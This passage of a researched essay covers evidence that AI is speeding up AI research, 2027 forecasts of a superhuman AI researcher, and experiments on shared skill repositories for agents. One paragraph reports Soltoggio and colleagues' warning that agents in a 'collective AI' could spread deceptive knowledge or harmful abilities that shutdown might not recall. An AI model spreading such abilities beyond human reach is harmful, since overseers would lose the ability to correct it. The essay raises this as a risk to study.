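Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the evidence needed to assess the argument about compute. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned that such scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that almost all the available evidence comes from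 what companies choose to release.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Part of the progress comes from bigger training runs, which AI researchers don't speed up. If algorithms account for half of progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

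That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the figure of ten depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour accounted for 30% of research output, speeding up algorithms 2.5 times would take about 21 times as much labour, but if it accounted for 70%, it would take less than four times as much. Still, if METR's estimate is even roughly right, the compute bottleneck has not stopped AI from speeding up research so far.

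We can't tell from the speed-up whether λ exceeds β. Whichever is larger, research accelerates while AI is taking over the work, because labour rises quickly from a low base. In the table's case where growth doesn't run away (λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8), if automation suddenly made research labour ten times as large, research would immediately go about three times as fast. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 23% longer than the last, but efficiency would rise about 46-fold before research slowed to its original pace. An observer in the first year or two would see a dramatic acceleration and could easily mistake it for the start of a singularity.

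### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its mind because of METR's assessment. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the group's timelines were only slightly shorter than before. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

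They start with the part of the speed-up due to AI. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be speeding progress up to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had also expected a smaller speed-up, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

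Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to predict when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research led by AI gives late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. The group's own model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today, but a later date if the runs must also match a much smaller speed-up in May.

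The methods give similar dates, but they share much of their evidence. Nearly all of it concerns one company, and several methods lean on METR's guess about AI's contribution or on what staff say about themselves. The forecast is a serious reading of new evidence by people who had expected slower progress. They published it quickly and acknowledged possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. The forecast is much weaker evidence about what happens after a superhuman researcher arrives, because that depends on λ, β and the compute bottleneck, none of which anyone has determined precisely.

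### Whether institutions will set the pace

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a very different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and regard it as a transformative technology, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. They want to study how regulators and companies could safely shorten such delays, which they don't regard as permanent. Their view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay from the year before, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

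Much of this is compatible with the AI Futures forecast. Slow hospitals and regulators would delay the benefits of AI, but an AI laboratory doesn't need a clinical trial before it trains its next model. Research inside a few companies could speed up enormously while most of the economy changed at its usual pace. This would not yet be a singularity by Ulam's or Kurzweil's definition, which requires human life to change, although Good's intelligence explosion might be well under way.

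Kapoor and colleagues' other argument does apply to AI research itself. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has progressed rapidly, and open-ended tasks, where it has progressed much less. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely mostly on tasks that are easy to check, as does METR's index. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

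If they are right, open-ended judgement is another bottleneck, and more computing power might not remove it. Even if agents could write code and run experiments a hundred times faster, people would still have to decide which questions were worth asking. But the finding applies only to the agents they tested, and their first results may soon be out of date. They plan to repeat the evaluation regularly with newer models, which should show whether the gap is closing.

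## How a shared skill repository works

Kapoor and colleagues see a divide between work that is easy to check and work that isn't, and this divide matters for skill repositories too. A repository is only useful if it keeps good lessons and drops bad ones, so a person or a program has to tell them apart. This is hard, and the problem comes up at nearly every stage between one agent's task and the next agent's use of what the first one learned.

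### From one agent's task to another's

The agent in the opening example repaired the dates in a supplier's sales file. While an agent like this works, the program around its model can record every action and result. Ma and colleagues, whose SkillClaw system revised its skills overnight, keep the whole record because most failures come from slips that the final answer doesn't reveal, such as passing a wrong argument or skipping a check.

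Next, a model reads the record and writes a procedure. The hard part is deciding what to leave out. Another firm has no use for the supplier's name, but it needs to know the kind of file in which dates turn into text. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *FederatedSkill*, instruct the model to drop values and identifiers that belong to a single task. In *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), agents play the building game Minecraft, and the model separates each day's private memories, such as the location of a camp, from lessons that would help in any world. Only the lessons go to the group, along with the conditions under which they apply.

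A single record is often not enough evidence for changing a skill, since a fix may have worked only because of a quirk in one firm's files. Ma and colleagues therefore group the day's records by the skill the agents used. If a skill succeeded for five users and failed for two, comparing their records shows where it fails. The agent that revises skills can then rewrite the skill, create a new one or make no change.

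SkillClaw then tests each revision against the old version on tasks from that day. Only six of the 24 nightly verdicts in the six-day trial put new or revised text into use. One of the successful skills was an instruction for agents to confirm that a file exists before trying to read it.

The log of these verdicts makes the trial's results look weaker. The second rise in the search score, from 30% to 35%, and the entire rise in the safety score came after nights when no skill changed. The system had only retested its existing skills and kept the higher score. Those gains may be luck, although the early gains in the other two categories did follow a new skill.

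*Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoLib, a Microsoft system in which the model has to judge its own work without outside feedback. For programming problems, it writes its own tests and counts how many its program passes. On one set of problems, these scores ranked a correct program above an incorrect one only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judging their work was easier for Yang and colleagues' agents, because they learned from the benchmark after each task whether they had passed. Few office jobs provide that feedback, and the faulty import in the example produced no error message.

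The system then files the procedure under a name and a short description. Liang and colleagues, who run SkillNet, collected over 600,000 candidate skills and kept more than 500,000 after removing duplicates and incomplete entries. A model grades each skill as good, average or poor on safety, completeness, cost, ease of maintenance and whether it runs. Three reviewers with doctoral-level training graded a random sample of 200 skills and agreed closely with the model. Still, Liang and colleagues don't consider the safety grade a substitute for a proper security check.

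When another agent gets a similar task, it searches the store. OpenKAGE shows each agent the 20 skills with the best records, plus any that match its current goal. EvoLib narrows the choice to lessons that resemble the task, then draws from them at random, favouring those that have led to good solutions or to useful later lessons. (In a very large store, the search itself becomes a source of errors.)

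Each use produces a new record, and the cycle starts again. In OpenKAGE, every skill has a count of its successes and failures, and only its author can revise or retire it. Agents using *cq* can confirm that an entry works or flag it as out of date. EvoLib tries to merge each new lesson with the most similar old one. Microsoft's *EvoLib* says this merging makes lessons general enough to use elsewhere. Such refinement can shrink a library without reducing performance. In *SkillAxe* (2026), an agent solved 16% of 50 spreadsheet tasks without skills, and 52% with either 69 unrefined skills or 22 refined ones.

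People still do much of this work. Users choose the tasks, which determines what agents get the chance to learn. Developers write the instructions that define a useful lesson. Liang and colleagues check random samples by hand, and *cq* includes a screen for human review. SkillClaw needs nothing from people beyond ordinary use, which saves effort but leaves no reviewer who might notice an unsafe procedure.

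A shared skill repository also requires extra computing. OpenKAGE's agents processed about 4.2 times as much text as agents with no memory or skills, and a complete run took 1.6 times as long. EvoLib uses 13% to 46% of its model calls to score, extract and merge lessons, and the rest to solve problems.

### Examples, text, code or weights

Agents can share more than written procedures. Soltoggio and colleagues compare the options by how much computing they need beforehand, how much data the agents send and how well they protect privacy. In general, an agent that does more computing before sharing has less data to send. The table adapts their comparison to the systems described here.

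| What agents share | Cost | Privacy | Use by other base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples or full records | Little preparation, but a lot to send and store | Poor, since they may contain customers' data | Possible, though each agent must still work out the lesson |
| Text | A model must write and check it; very little to send | Better, if the model removes the details | Usually works, with smaller gains |
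| Code | As for text, plus test runs | As for text, though it reveals exactly how a method works | Works if the agents have the same tools |
| Small sets of weights | Training for every task; more to send than text | Examples can stay at home | Only with the same or a compatible network |

SkillClaw sends full records to a central server. Yang and colleagues object that a record may contain a confidential spreadsheet, so their agents upload only proposed edits to the skills. This protects users as long as the model leaves the confidential details out of those edits. *RELIC* (2026) goes further by having agents share written principles and keep their code private. The receiving agent gets less information and has to work out its own implementation, and someone could still infer private facts from the principles.

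Skills written as text for one base model can also help another. In *EvoMoSkill* (2026), researchers built skill libraries for three models and tested each library on the other two, using three benchmarks. In all 18 combinations, the model scored higher with the borrowed library than with no skills, by 3 to 50 percentage points. But models always did better with the library built for them.

Borrowed skills can also make a model perform worse. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), a study of robots, researchers added skills from other tasks to the skill for the task at hand. Three of the four models then succeeded more often on the first attempt, but the fourth model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 52.5%.

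### From Voyager to "collective AI"

*Voyager* (2023) introduced an agent that taught itself to play Minecraft and kept what it learned in a growing library of code. As *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains, one part of the system chose the next task, another wrote a program to do it and a third checked the result. The check might show, for example, that the agent had too little iron for a sword, and the agent would try again. Programs that worked went into the library, where later programs could build on them. The agent could also use its library in a new Minecraft world for tasks it had never seen. However, no other agents added to the library, so Voyager learned only from its own experience.

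*Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2023) spreads learning over many agents, a problem it calls SKILL, for "Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning". In one example, people in different cities teach their own agents to recognise local landmarks. The agents then pool what they know, so every traveller can identify landmarks anywhere.

The test used 102 image-recognition tasks, such as telling apart 102 kinds of flower, with about two million training images in all. Every agent had the same frozen network of 22.9 million weights. For each task, an agent trained a small add-on and sent it to all the others, until every agent could do every task. The flower add-on has about 230,000 numbers, or 1% of the network's size.

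Adding a task did not damage the earlier add-ons, whereas retraining the whole network might have. The agents had difficulty choosing which add-on to use. With one task they had no choice to make, but with 102 tasks the better of two methods matched images to the right task 87% of the time.

In 2024, Soltoggio and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious system, a "collective AI" that would link agents all over the world without a central server. If one agent met a new cyberattack and found a defence, the rest would quickly become immune. Other robots would not need to repeat one robot's dangerous mistake to learn from it, and the collective would lose little of its knowledge if a few agents were lost.

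The researchers cited the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who share everything through a single hive mind, as an example of how science fiction expresses fears about such systems. They named two main risks. The first is that agents might pick up wrong or deliberately deceptive knowledge, which sharing would spread quickly. As precautions, they suggested sharing only within a trusted group and testing knowledge before using it. The second risk is that a harmful or illegal ability might reach many agents before people could step in. Deleting it from some of them, or even shutting those agents down, might not get rid of it.

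The researchers' main reassurance was that each agent would keep its own goals. In Loughborough University's *Top computer scientists say the future of artificial intelligence...*, Soltoggio said this would produce "a democracy of AI agents" and make domination by a few large systems less likely. That may be true, but it does little about the second risk, because independent agents can still copy the same harmful skill and nobody can recall it without a central authority. The researchers concede that responsibility in such a collective might be unclear.

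Soltoggio also predicted that large, expensive models that can't share or keep learning would not survive in a future where agents share knowledge. So far, developers have mostly avoided the problem by leaving large models frozen and giving them a shared store of text and code.

### How much sharing added in 2026

Results are available for five systems from 2026. None of them changed its base model, so any gains came from stored lessons or extra computing. But the researchers made quite different comparisons, and only two test whether agents do better by sharing than by learning alone.

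| System | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SkillNet (Liang and colleagues) | Agents with skills and without | Average reward 40% higher, with 30% fewer steps |
| SkillClaw (Ma and colleagues) | The first day and the sixth | 6 to 12 points higher |
| EvoLib (Xu and colleagues) | A library shared across problems and the best rival method at the same cost | 0 to 8 points higher |
| OpenKAGE (Yuan and colleagues) | Groups that shared and groups that didn't | 6 of 30 agents reached a difficult goal, against 2 of 30 |
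| FederatedSkill (Yang and colleagues) | The same agents sharing and learning alone | 45.8% of tasks solved, against 37.4% |

SkillNet's result shows that good skills help. On simulated household tasks, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from about 60 to 91. However, the researchers made the skills for these tests from recordings of experts doing similar tasks, so the result is little evidence of how well the half-million skills in the repository work. SkillClaw's trial had no group of users whose agents learned separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from pooling eight users' records and how much a single user's agent would have achieved alone.

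EvoLib shares lessons between problems rather than between agents, since one model works through all the problems. On questions from a hard school mathematics competition, it raised the model's score from 57% to 77%. The same model reached 74% without the library when it used the same amount of computing to answer each question many times and pick the best answer, so the library itself added about three points. Xu and colleagues also gave each problem its own separate library, which did worse than the shared one, so some lessons did carry over between problems.

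FederatedSkill provides the cleanest test of sharing. Yang and colleagues gave three copies of the same agent a series of increasingly hard tasks in each of 20 kinds of office work, such as planning a factory's production. Together, the three agents gathered three times as much experience as one, and sharing it raised the number of tasks each solved by a little over a fifth. The agents failed every task in six kinds of work, with or without sharing, which Yang and colleagues attributed to the limits of the base model.

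The gain was smaller, about six points, when the three agents had different base models. In this setup, the central server wrote a tailored library for each agent. For five kinds of work, the researchers also tried giving all three agents the same library. When the results for these five are combined, the agents solved 46% of tasks alone, 50% with the common library and 60% with tailored ones. In this small sample, most of the benefit came from adapting the lessons to each model rather than from pooling them.

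OpenKAGE tested groups of three agents over 30 days of game time. Each agent played in its own copy of the same world and could pass on knowledge but not materials. The difficult goal was to obtain obsidian, a hard rock that players need for a gateway to the Nether, another realm. Four agents in the sharing groups entered the Nether, compared with one in the other groups.

These numbers are too small to prove much. If sharing made no difference, chance would produce a gap of six to two or larger in its favour about one time in eight. Deaths were nearly the same, at 16.2 per agent with sharing and 17.4 without. The agents certainly used one another's work, since more than 60% of the skills they ran came from another member of the group. But the other two members had written about two-thirds of the library, so we would expect roughly that share if agents chose skills regardless of who wrote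 them.

Yuan and colleagues also tried having agents share lessons word for word, without merging them. None of the 30 agents that did this obtained obsidian, and only 14 made diamond tools, compared with 21 of the agents that shared nothing. One possible reason is that the agents had to read many accounts of the same failure when they needed one clear rule. In a separate test, new agents with a weaker base model inherited an earlier group's knowledge. Seven of nine found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started without it.

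### Why N agents learn at most about N times faster

Sharing lets agents divide the work of learning. If one agent needs 1,000 hours to learn 1,000 tasks, ten agents can each learn 100 tasks in 100 hours and then exchange results. Ge and colleagues treat an N-fold speed-up as the ideal for N agents and expect the real speed-up to be lower.

The ideal is hard to beat because a single agent could do everything the ten agents do by taking their turns one after another, in ten times the time. If ten agents could learn the tasks 20 times as fast as one, the single agent could copy their method and beat its own best time, which is impossible. The argument assumes that the lone agent doesn't forget what it has learned and can reach all the same places. A robot can't explore a desert and a forest at once, so a group of N agents may sometimes learn a little more than N times as fast as one. Soltoggio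 and colleagues allow for this in a sketch of the results they hope for, but the curves in it are fictional.

Overhead reduces the speed-up, because agents have to send their lessons, receive other agents' lessons and combine them with what they already know. Receiving is the main obstacle in a large group, because if every agent has to take in every lesson, adding agents doesn't reduce that work. The table shows how much faster a group learns when taking in a lesson takes 1% or 10% as much work as learning it from scratch.

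| Agents | No overhead | Receiving costs 1% | Receiving costs 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |

If receiving a lesson takes 10% of the work of learning it, no number of agents can learn more than ten times as fast as one. The same limit applies to the earlier example of a program that spends a tenth of its time on a step nobody can speed up. Ge and colleagues aimed for at least half the ideal speed-up. With 102 agents, that requires receiving a lesson to take no more than about 1% of the work of learning it, which helps to explain why they made their add-ons so small. They report coming close to the full N-fold speed-up, even when communication is counted as part of the computation.

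A skill repository can avoid much of this overhead because agents look up a skill only when they need it, instead of taking in every lesson. Soltoggio and colleagues call this sharing on demand. The work then shifts to searching the repository and to testing and merging its entries. An agent may also miss a useful skill because nothing prompted it to search.

The N-fold limit also assumes that the agents learn different things. Ge and colleagues assigned each task to one agent, but nobody divides tasks this way among agents working for separate customers. If a million of them hit the same faulty import on the same morning, together they learn only one lesson.

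## What happens when a skill repository grows large

The number of files in a repository is a poor guide to its value because many agents may write down the same lesson. Evaluating a repository requires separate measures of how many skills it holds, how many of them agents use, and how much better the agents do their work.

A skill library can grow while the agents using it get worse at their tasks. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Yubo Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, describes an experiment with AutoRefine, a system that regularly merges and deletes its agents' skills. When the researchers switched this maintenance off, the library became 4.5 times as large, but the share of it in use fell from 71% to 8%, so the agents used about half as many skills in total. They also passed 31.1% of travel-planning tasks instead of 35.6%.

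Frequent skill use doesn't guarantee better work either. The same survey reports results from SkillFlow-Bench, a set of 166 tasks on which agents write and revise their own skills. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 62.7% of the tasks without skills and 71.1% with them. Kimi K2.5 had a skill-use rate of 67% but gained only 0.6 points, and GPT 5.3 Codex did six points worse.

### Gains that level off

Fan, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Resource2Skill*, measured how the quality of an agent's work changes as its skill library grows from nothing. They used AI to turn tutorial videos, code, articles and finished examples into skills for seven kinds of software work, including spreadsheets, web pages and music production. An agent running on GPT-5.4 then did 80 assignments in each field, first with no skills and then with larger and larger parts of the library. An AI judge scored the results without knowing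 how much of the library the agent had been given.

Scores rose in every field with each increase in library size, but most of the gain came early. The first 200 skills added 14.2 points for spreadsheets and 3.1 for music. Going from 400 skills to the full library added at most 0.8 points in any field. The full spreadsheet library of 632 skills added 17.8 points, so the first 200 skills, fewer than a third of the total, provided about four-fifths of the gain.

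The early skills cover common operations, and the later ones fill gaps. A set of 80 ordinary tasks will seldom include the unusual one that the 600th skill is for. To measure how much such skills help when they are needed, Fan and colleagues collected tasks that a library of 891 skills did not cover and let the system create up to 100 new skills from material it found online. The average score on these tasks rose from 41.2% to 62.8%. The same additions raised the score on ordinary tasks by only 0.7 points.

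The larger gain is close to a best case, because the researchers chose tasks that needed skills the library lacked. Even so, it shows that the curve flattened because adding skills no longer helped with familiar work, while the library still lacked many skills that would help with unfamiliar work.

There is also a general reason to expect performance on any fixed set of tasks to level off. As a library grows, the closest skill to each task becomes a better match, so the agent has less adapting to do. Once the match is perfect, another skill can't improve it, but the agent may still fail to carry out the procedure, however good the instructions are.

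### Choosing from a long list

A larger library also makes the right skill harder to find. Xiaoxiao Li (2026) tested skill selection separately in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each received a task and a list of 5 to 200 short skill descriptions, and had to pick the one correct skill without carrying out the task. They chose correctly more than 90% of the time from lists of up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from a list of 200.

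Xiaoxiao Li proposes this formula for the share of correct choices:

accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ) − ε × I

N is the number of skills in the list. α (alpha) is the accuracy with a very short list. κ (kappa) is the capacity, the list length at which accuracy has fallen to half of α. γ (gamma) sets how steeply accuracy falls around that length. I measures how similar the skills are to one another, and ε (epsilon) is how badly this similarity affects the model.

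The published fit uses only the first part of the formula. For GPT-4o-mini, κ is 91.8, γ is 1.72 and α is about 0.97. With 50 skills, N/κ is 0.545, and raising that to the power 1.72 gives 0.35. Accuracy is then 0.97/(1 + 0.35), or about 72%. The same calculation gives 90% for 20 skills, 45% for 100 and 20% for 200.

The fitted curve falls gradually, from 90% accuracy to 20% as the list grows tenfold, although the paper calls this pattern a phase transition, like water freezing. The formula also can't hold for very large libraries. Because γ is above 1, the predicted accuracy eventually falls faster than 1/N, the accuracy of a random guess among N skills. Beyond roughly 47,000 skills, the formula predicts that the model would do worse than guessing.

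(The survey by Yubo Li credits this study with a gentler decline, from 96–98% at 16 to 32 skills to 64% at 256. The study itself tested no list longer than 200.)

The number of skills is only part of the problem. In another experiment, Xiaoxiao Li gave both models 20 clearly different skills, and they chose correctly every time. When the 20 consisted of ten skills and a close competitor for each, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. With two competitors for each of the ten skills, GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%. Adding long instructions to each description made no clear difference.

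Some of these errors might be harmless. The competitors listed in the paper's appendix include "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers" for "Calculate Sum", and any of the three would give the right answer. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the capacity of about 90 skills is best read as a result for those two models reading one undivided list. The effect of similar skills is probably more general, since it also appears in much larger tests with newer models.

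### Searching a large store

No agent could read 100,000 skill descriptions before every task, so large repositories need a search program that picks out a few candidates. *SkillZip* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such programs as the library grew from 200 to 100,000 skills. SkillDAG, the rival method, links whole skills in a graph, a network that records how they are related. SkillZip divides each skill into parts, such as its inputs, operations and checks, and links those. The tasks stayed the same, so every added skill was a possible distraction.

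| Skills in the library | SkillDAG ranks the right skill first | SkillZip ranks the right skill first | SkillDAG confuses similar skills | SkillZip confuses similar skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 72.1% | 78.3% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 52.4% | 68.9% | 34.5% | 9.8% |
| 100,000 | 41.8% | 65.1% | 48.2% | 12.4% |

Both methods decline steadily as the library grows, without collapsing. From 1,000 skills upwards, SkillDAG loses 11 to 14 points with each tenfold increase, and SkillZip loses 4 or 5. The formula for undivided lists, extrapolated to 1,000 skills, would give an accuracy below 2%. SkillDAG reaches 67% at that size because it searches the library instead of giving the model the whole list to read.

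Similarity between skills again caused the decline. SkillDAG's rate of confusing similar skills rose by 40 points, more than its first-choice accuracy fell. A skill for cleaning a table and one for summarising it may both begin by reading a file, tidying the headings and counting the rows. Comparing their parts can reveal differences between skills that look nearly identical when compared as wholes.

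Embedding search, a common method, did badly in both studies that tried it. It turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In the library of 1,000 skills, it ranked the right skill first only 3.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues suspect that standard wording shared by many skills makes them look alike. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, nearly all the benefit of the library depended on choosing skills well. Agents scored 57.3% with no skills, 58.0% with skills drawn at random, 60.0% with skills found by embedding, and 68.9% when a keyword search used the library's categories to make a shortlist and a language model chose from it.

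*SkillCoach* (2026) points out that many tests give an agent only the skills it needs. These tests check whether the agent can follow a skill's instructions, but not whether it can find the right skill in a large repository. The paper's own stress test adds real but unneeded skills until the repository holds about 50,000.

An agent may also fail to look for a skill, in which case a better search program doesn't help. *Skill-Use* (2026) gave agents the right skill alone or among 9, 19 or 29 others. Most of the decline came between one skill and ten, with little change from there to 30. The agents seldom picked a wrong skill. More often they used none, apparently because they judged nothing in the list relevant. The models in Xiaoxiao Li's test couldn't make this mistake, because their instructions told them to name a skill.

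Agents also load skills they don't need. According to Yubo Li, a study with 26,262 skills found that agents load skills about equally often whether or not they need one, and whether or not the right one is available.

### How far the remedies go

The simplest remedy for a long list of skills is to divide it into categories. The model first chooses a category, such as "adding numbers", and then one of the three skills in it. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, Xiaoxiao Li found that this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%.

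Suppose a model chooses correctly 90% of the time from 20 options, and every level of the hierarchy has 20. Two levels then hold 400 skills, with an accuracy of about 81%. Five levels hold 3.2 million, with an accuracy of about 59%. Each added level multiplies the number of skills by 20 and lowers accuracy by a tenth of its previous value, far less than the same growth would in an undivided list. This rough calculation assumes that the categories are as easy to tell apart as the skills were in the test, and someone has to keep them that way as new skills arrive.

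**Graphs.** The table above gives the best measurement of what a finer graph can do. SkillZip finds the right skill first more often with 100,000 skills than SkillDAG does with 2,000 (61.9%). By that measure, dividing skills into parts raises the limit at least fiftyfold but doesn't remove it, since SkillZip also gets worse with each increase in size.

**Compression.** SkillZip also finds routines that many skills share and stores each of them once, but only if the shared routine keeps its inputs, its links to other steps and the check that shows whether it worked. This reduces the text the agent reads for each task by about a third, but improves search only slightly. In the library of 1,000 skills, the right skill came first 71.8% of the time without compression and 73.6% with it. Without the division into parts, the figure was 66.7%.

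Careless compression can make agents perform worse. Tan and colleagues compared SkillZip with a general text-shortening program that produced instructions of the same length. Agents earned 33.3% of the available reward with SkillZip's version, 31.0% with uncompressed parts, and 25.5% with the general program's version, which had lost steps and checks that the procedures needed.

SkillZip could shrink a library of 200 skills 2.3-fold and one of 100,000 skills 4.3-fold. Larger libraries are more repetitive, so as a library grows, the number of skills increasingly overstates how much distinct content it has.

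**Merging and deleting.** Regular maintenance improved AutoRefine's results by 4.5 points. Yubo Li cites a similar result for another system, SkillOps, which completed 79.5% of simulated household tasks with maintenance and 71.9% without it. These figures show that clearing out a library helps, but not how large a well-kept library can become. Deletion also conflicts with the aim of keeping every lesson, since a skill that nobody has used for a year may still be needed for a rare job. A repository could move such skills to an archive that agents search only when the main store has nothing suitable.

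### Which skills are worth keeping

Even the right skill often isn't worth finding, which limits all these remedies. Yubo Li describes a test of 49 publicly available software engineering skills on about 565 tasks. On average, the skills raised the success rate by 1.2%. Seven helped, 39 made no improvement, and three made things worse.

Skills that agents write for themselves vary even more. The survey's best-supported conclusion is that libraries do better when new skills must pass a stricter check than the agent's own judgment. In the CoEvoSkills system, a separate model checks each proposed skill. Agents passed 71.1% of the tasks in SkillsBench, a widely used test of agent skills, with that check and 41.1% without it. On another benchmark, where agents must keep producing useful skills over 20 tasks, they performed far worse than people.

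People don't have to write the skills themselves. In Ni and colleagues' spreadsheet test, the larger model did better with a skill revised from its own runs than with the human-written one. Whether a skill has been checked seems to matter more than who wrote it. But most of the knowledge may still come from people. An AI wrote Fan and colleagues' skills, but it learned the procedures from tutorial videos of people at work. When the researchers left those videos out of the sources, the average score fell from 68.9% to 59.4%, most of the way back to the score with no skills.

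The effect of a skill library isn't simply the sum of the effects of its skills, so even a library of individually good skills may not be good as a whole. Suppose one skill has agents read 03/04 as 4 March and another has them read it as 3 April. Each works for the customers it came from. But if both go into a shared store with vague descriptions, some agents will fill a spreadsheet with wrong dates, which is worse than an import that visibly fails.

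In one study covered by Yubo Li's survey, realistic distractors eliminated the apparent benefit of carefully chosen skills. A system called SkillGen addresses part of this problem by counting both the tasks a new skill fixes and the tasks it breaks. A shared repository would also have to test each new skill alongside the existing ones. With 100,000 skills there are about five billion possible pairs, so it could test only the pairs most likely to conflict.

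### The same library with a better model

Most of these experiments keep the base model fixed while the library changes, but two also vary the model while keeping the library fixed. Tan and colleagues gave the same library of 1,000 skills to two models. The right skill was among the first five search results for 92.0% of tasks with MiniMax-M2.7 and 88.5% with the stronger gpt-5.2-codex. Yet gpt-5.2-codex earned 43.0% of the available reward, compared with 33.3% for MiniMax-M2.7. Both models often failed even though they had the right instructions for most tasks.

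Fan and colleagues tested four models with and without skills in all seven fields.

| Model | Average score without skills | With skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 34.7% | 42.8% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 41.4% | 51.9% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 66.9% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 65.8% | 13.9 |

Adding the library helped about as much as moving up one model size. GPT-5.4 Mini with skills scored the same as GPT-5.4 without them. The larger models gained more than the smaller ones, although Yubo Li notes several studies in which weaker models gained more. If the pattern in the table is typical, a better base model makes a library more valuable, and a curve that has flattened with one model could rise again with the next. Nobody in these experiments used the skills to build that next model, so the results don't show whether a library can help with that.

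The large tests also measure only the downside of growth. In the SkillZip experiment, the right skill was already in the library at 200 skills, so adding 99,800 more could only make it harder to find. In the Resource2Skill experiment, new skills could help as well as distract, but the test stopped below 1,000 skills in each field. Neither experiment tested the case that matters most for a worldwide repository, in which hundreds of thousands of new skills arrive together with new kinds of work.

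The experiments also reveal little about how a library develops over time, because the researchers mostly added finished skills rather than letting agents work, write and revise skills for years. SkillFlow-Bench follows a library as agents build it, but starts with an empty one for each of its 20 families of tasks. It therefore can't show whether skills from one kind of work help or hinder another, or whether agents with a good library write better skills than the agents before them.

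## What human culture shows about shared knowledge and acceleration

No experiment has followed a skill repository for years, but people have built up shared knowledge for far longer. That history is the main reason to think an intelligence explosion could come from many minds pooling what they know, without any one mind becoming much cleverer.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, make the boldest case for this. All three belong to a research team at Google. They think the usual picture of the singularity, in which a single machine raises itself to godlike intelligence, is almost certainly wrong. Their argument has four premises:

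1. Human intelligence belongs to groups more than to individuals.
2. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds, not from better brains.
3. AI has inherited this social intelligence, because language models learn from the record of what people have told one another.
4. Agents can form societies far larger and more flexible than human ones.

They support the first premise with the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, so the system as a whole was more intelligent than he was. They support the second with a series of leaps: primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members.

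The third premise rests partly on the researchers' own experiment. When models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through a hard problem, their reasoning often reads like a debate between several viewpoints, with questions and corrections. The models developed this habit even though training rewarded only correct answers, and the researchers found that it accounts for the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. As for the fourth premise, an agent can already copy itself, give each copy part of a task and combine the results, and the copies can do the same.

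They conclude that the next explosion will involve billions of people and eventually trillions of agents, with "intelligence growing like a city". They think it will need institutions with clear roles, just as a courtroom works whoever the judge is. They can write that the explosion is already here because they use "intelligence explosion" much more loosely than Good did, to mean any great rise in what a society can work out, even one that takes thousands of years.

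### From past leaps to the next one

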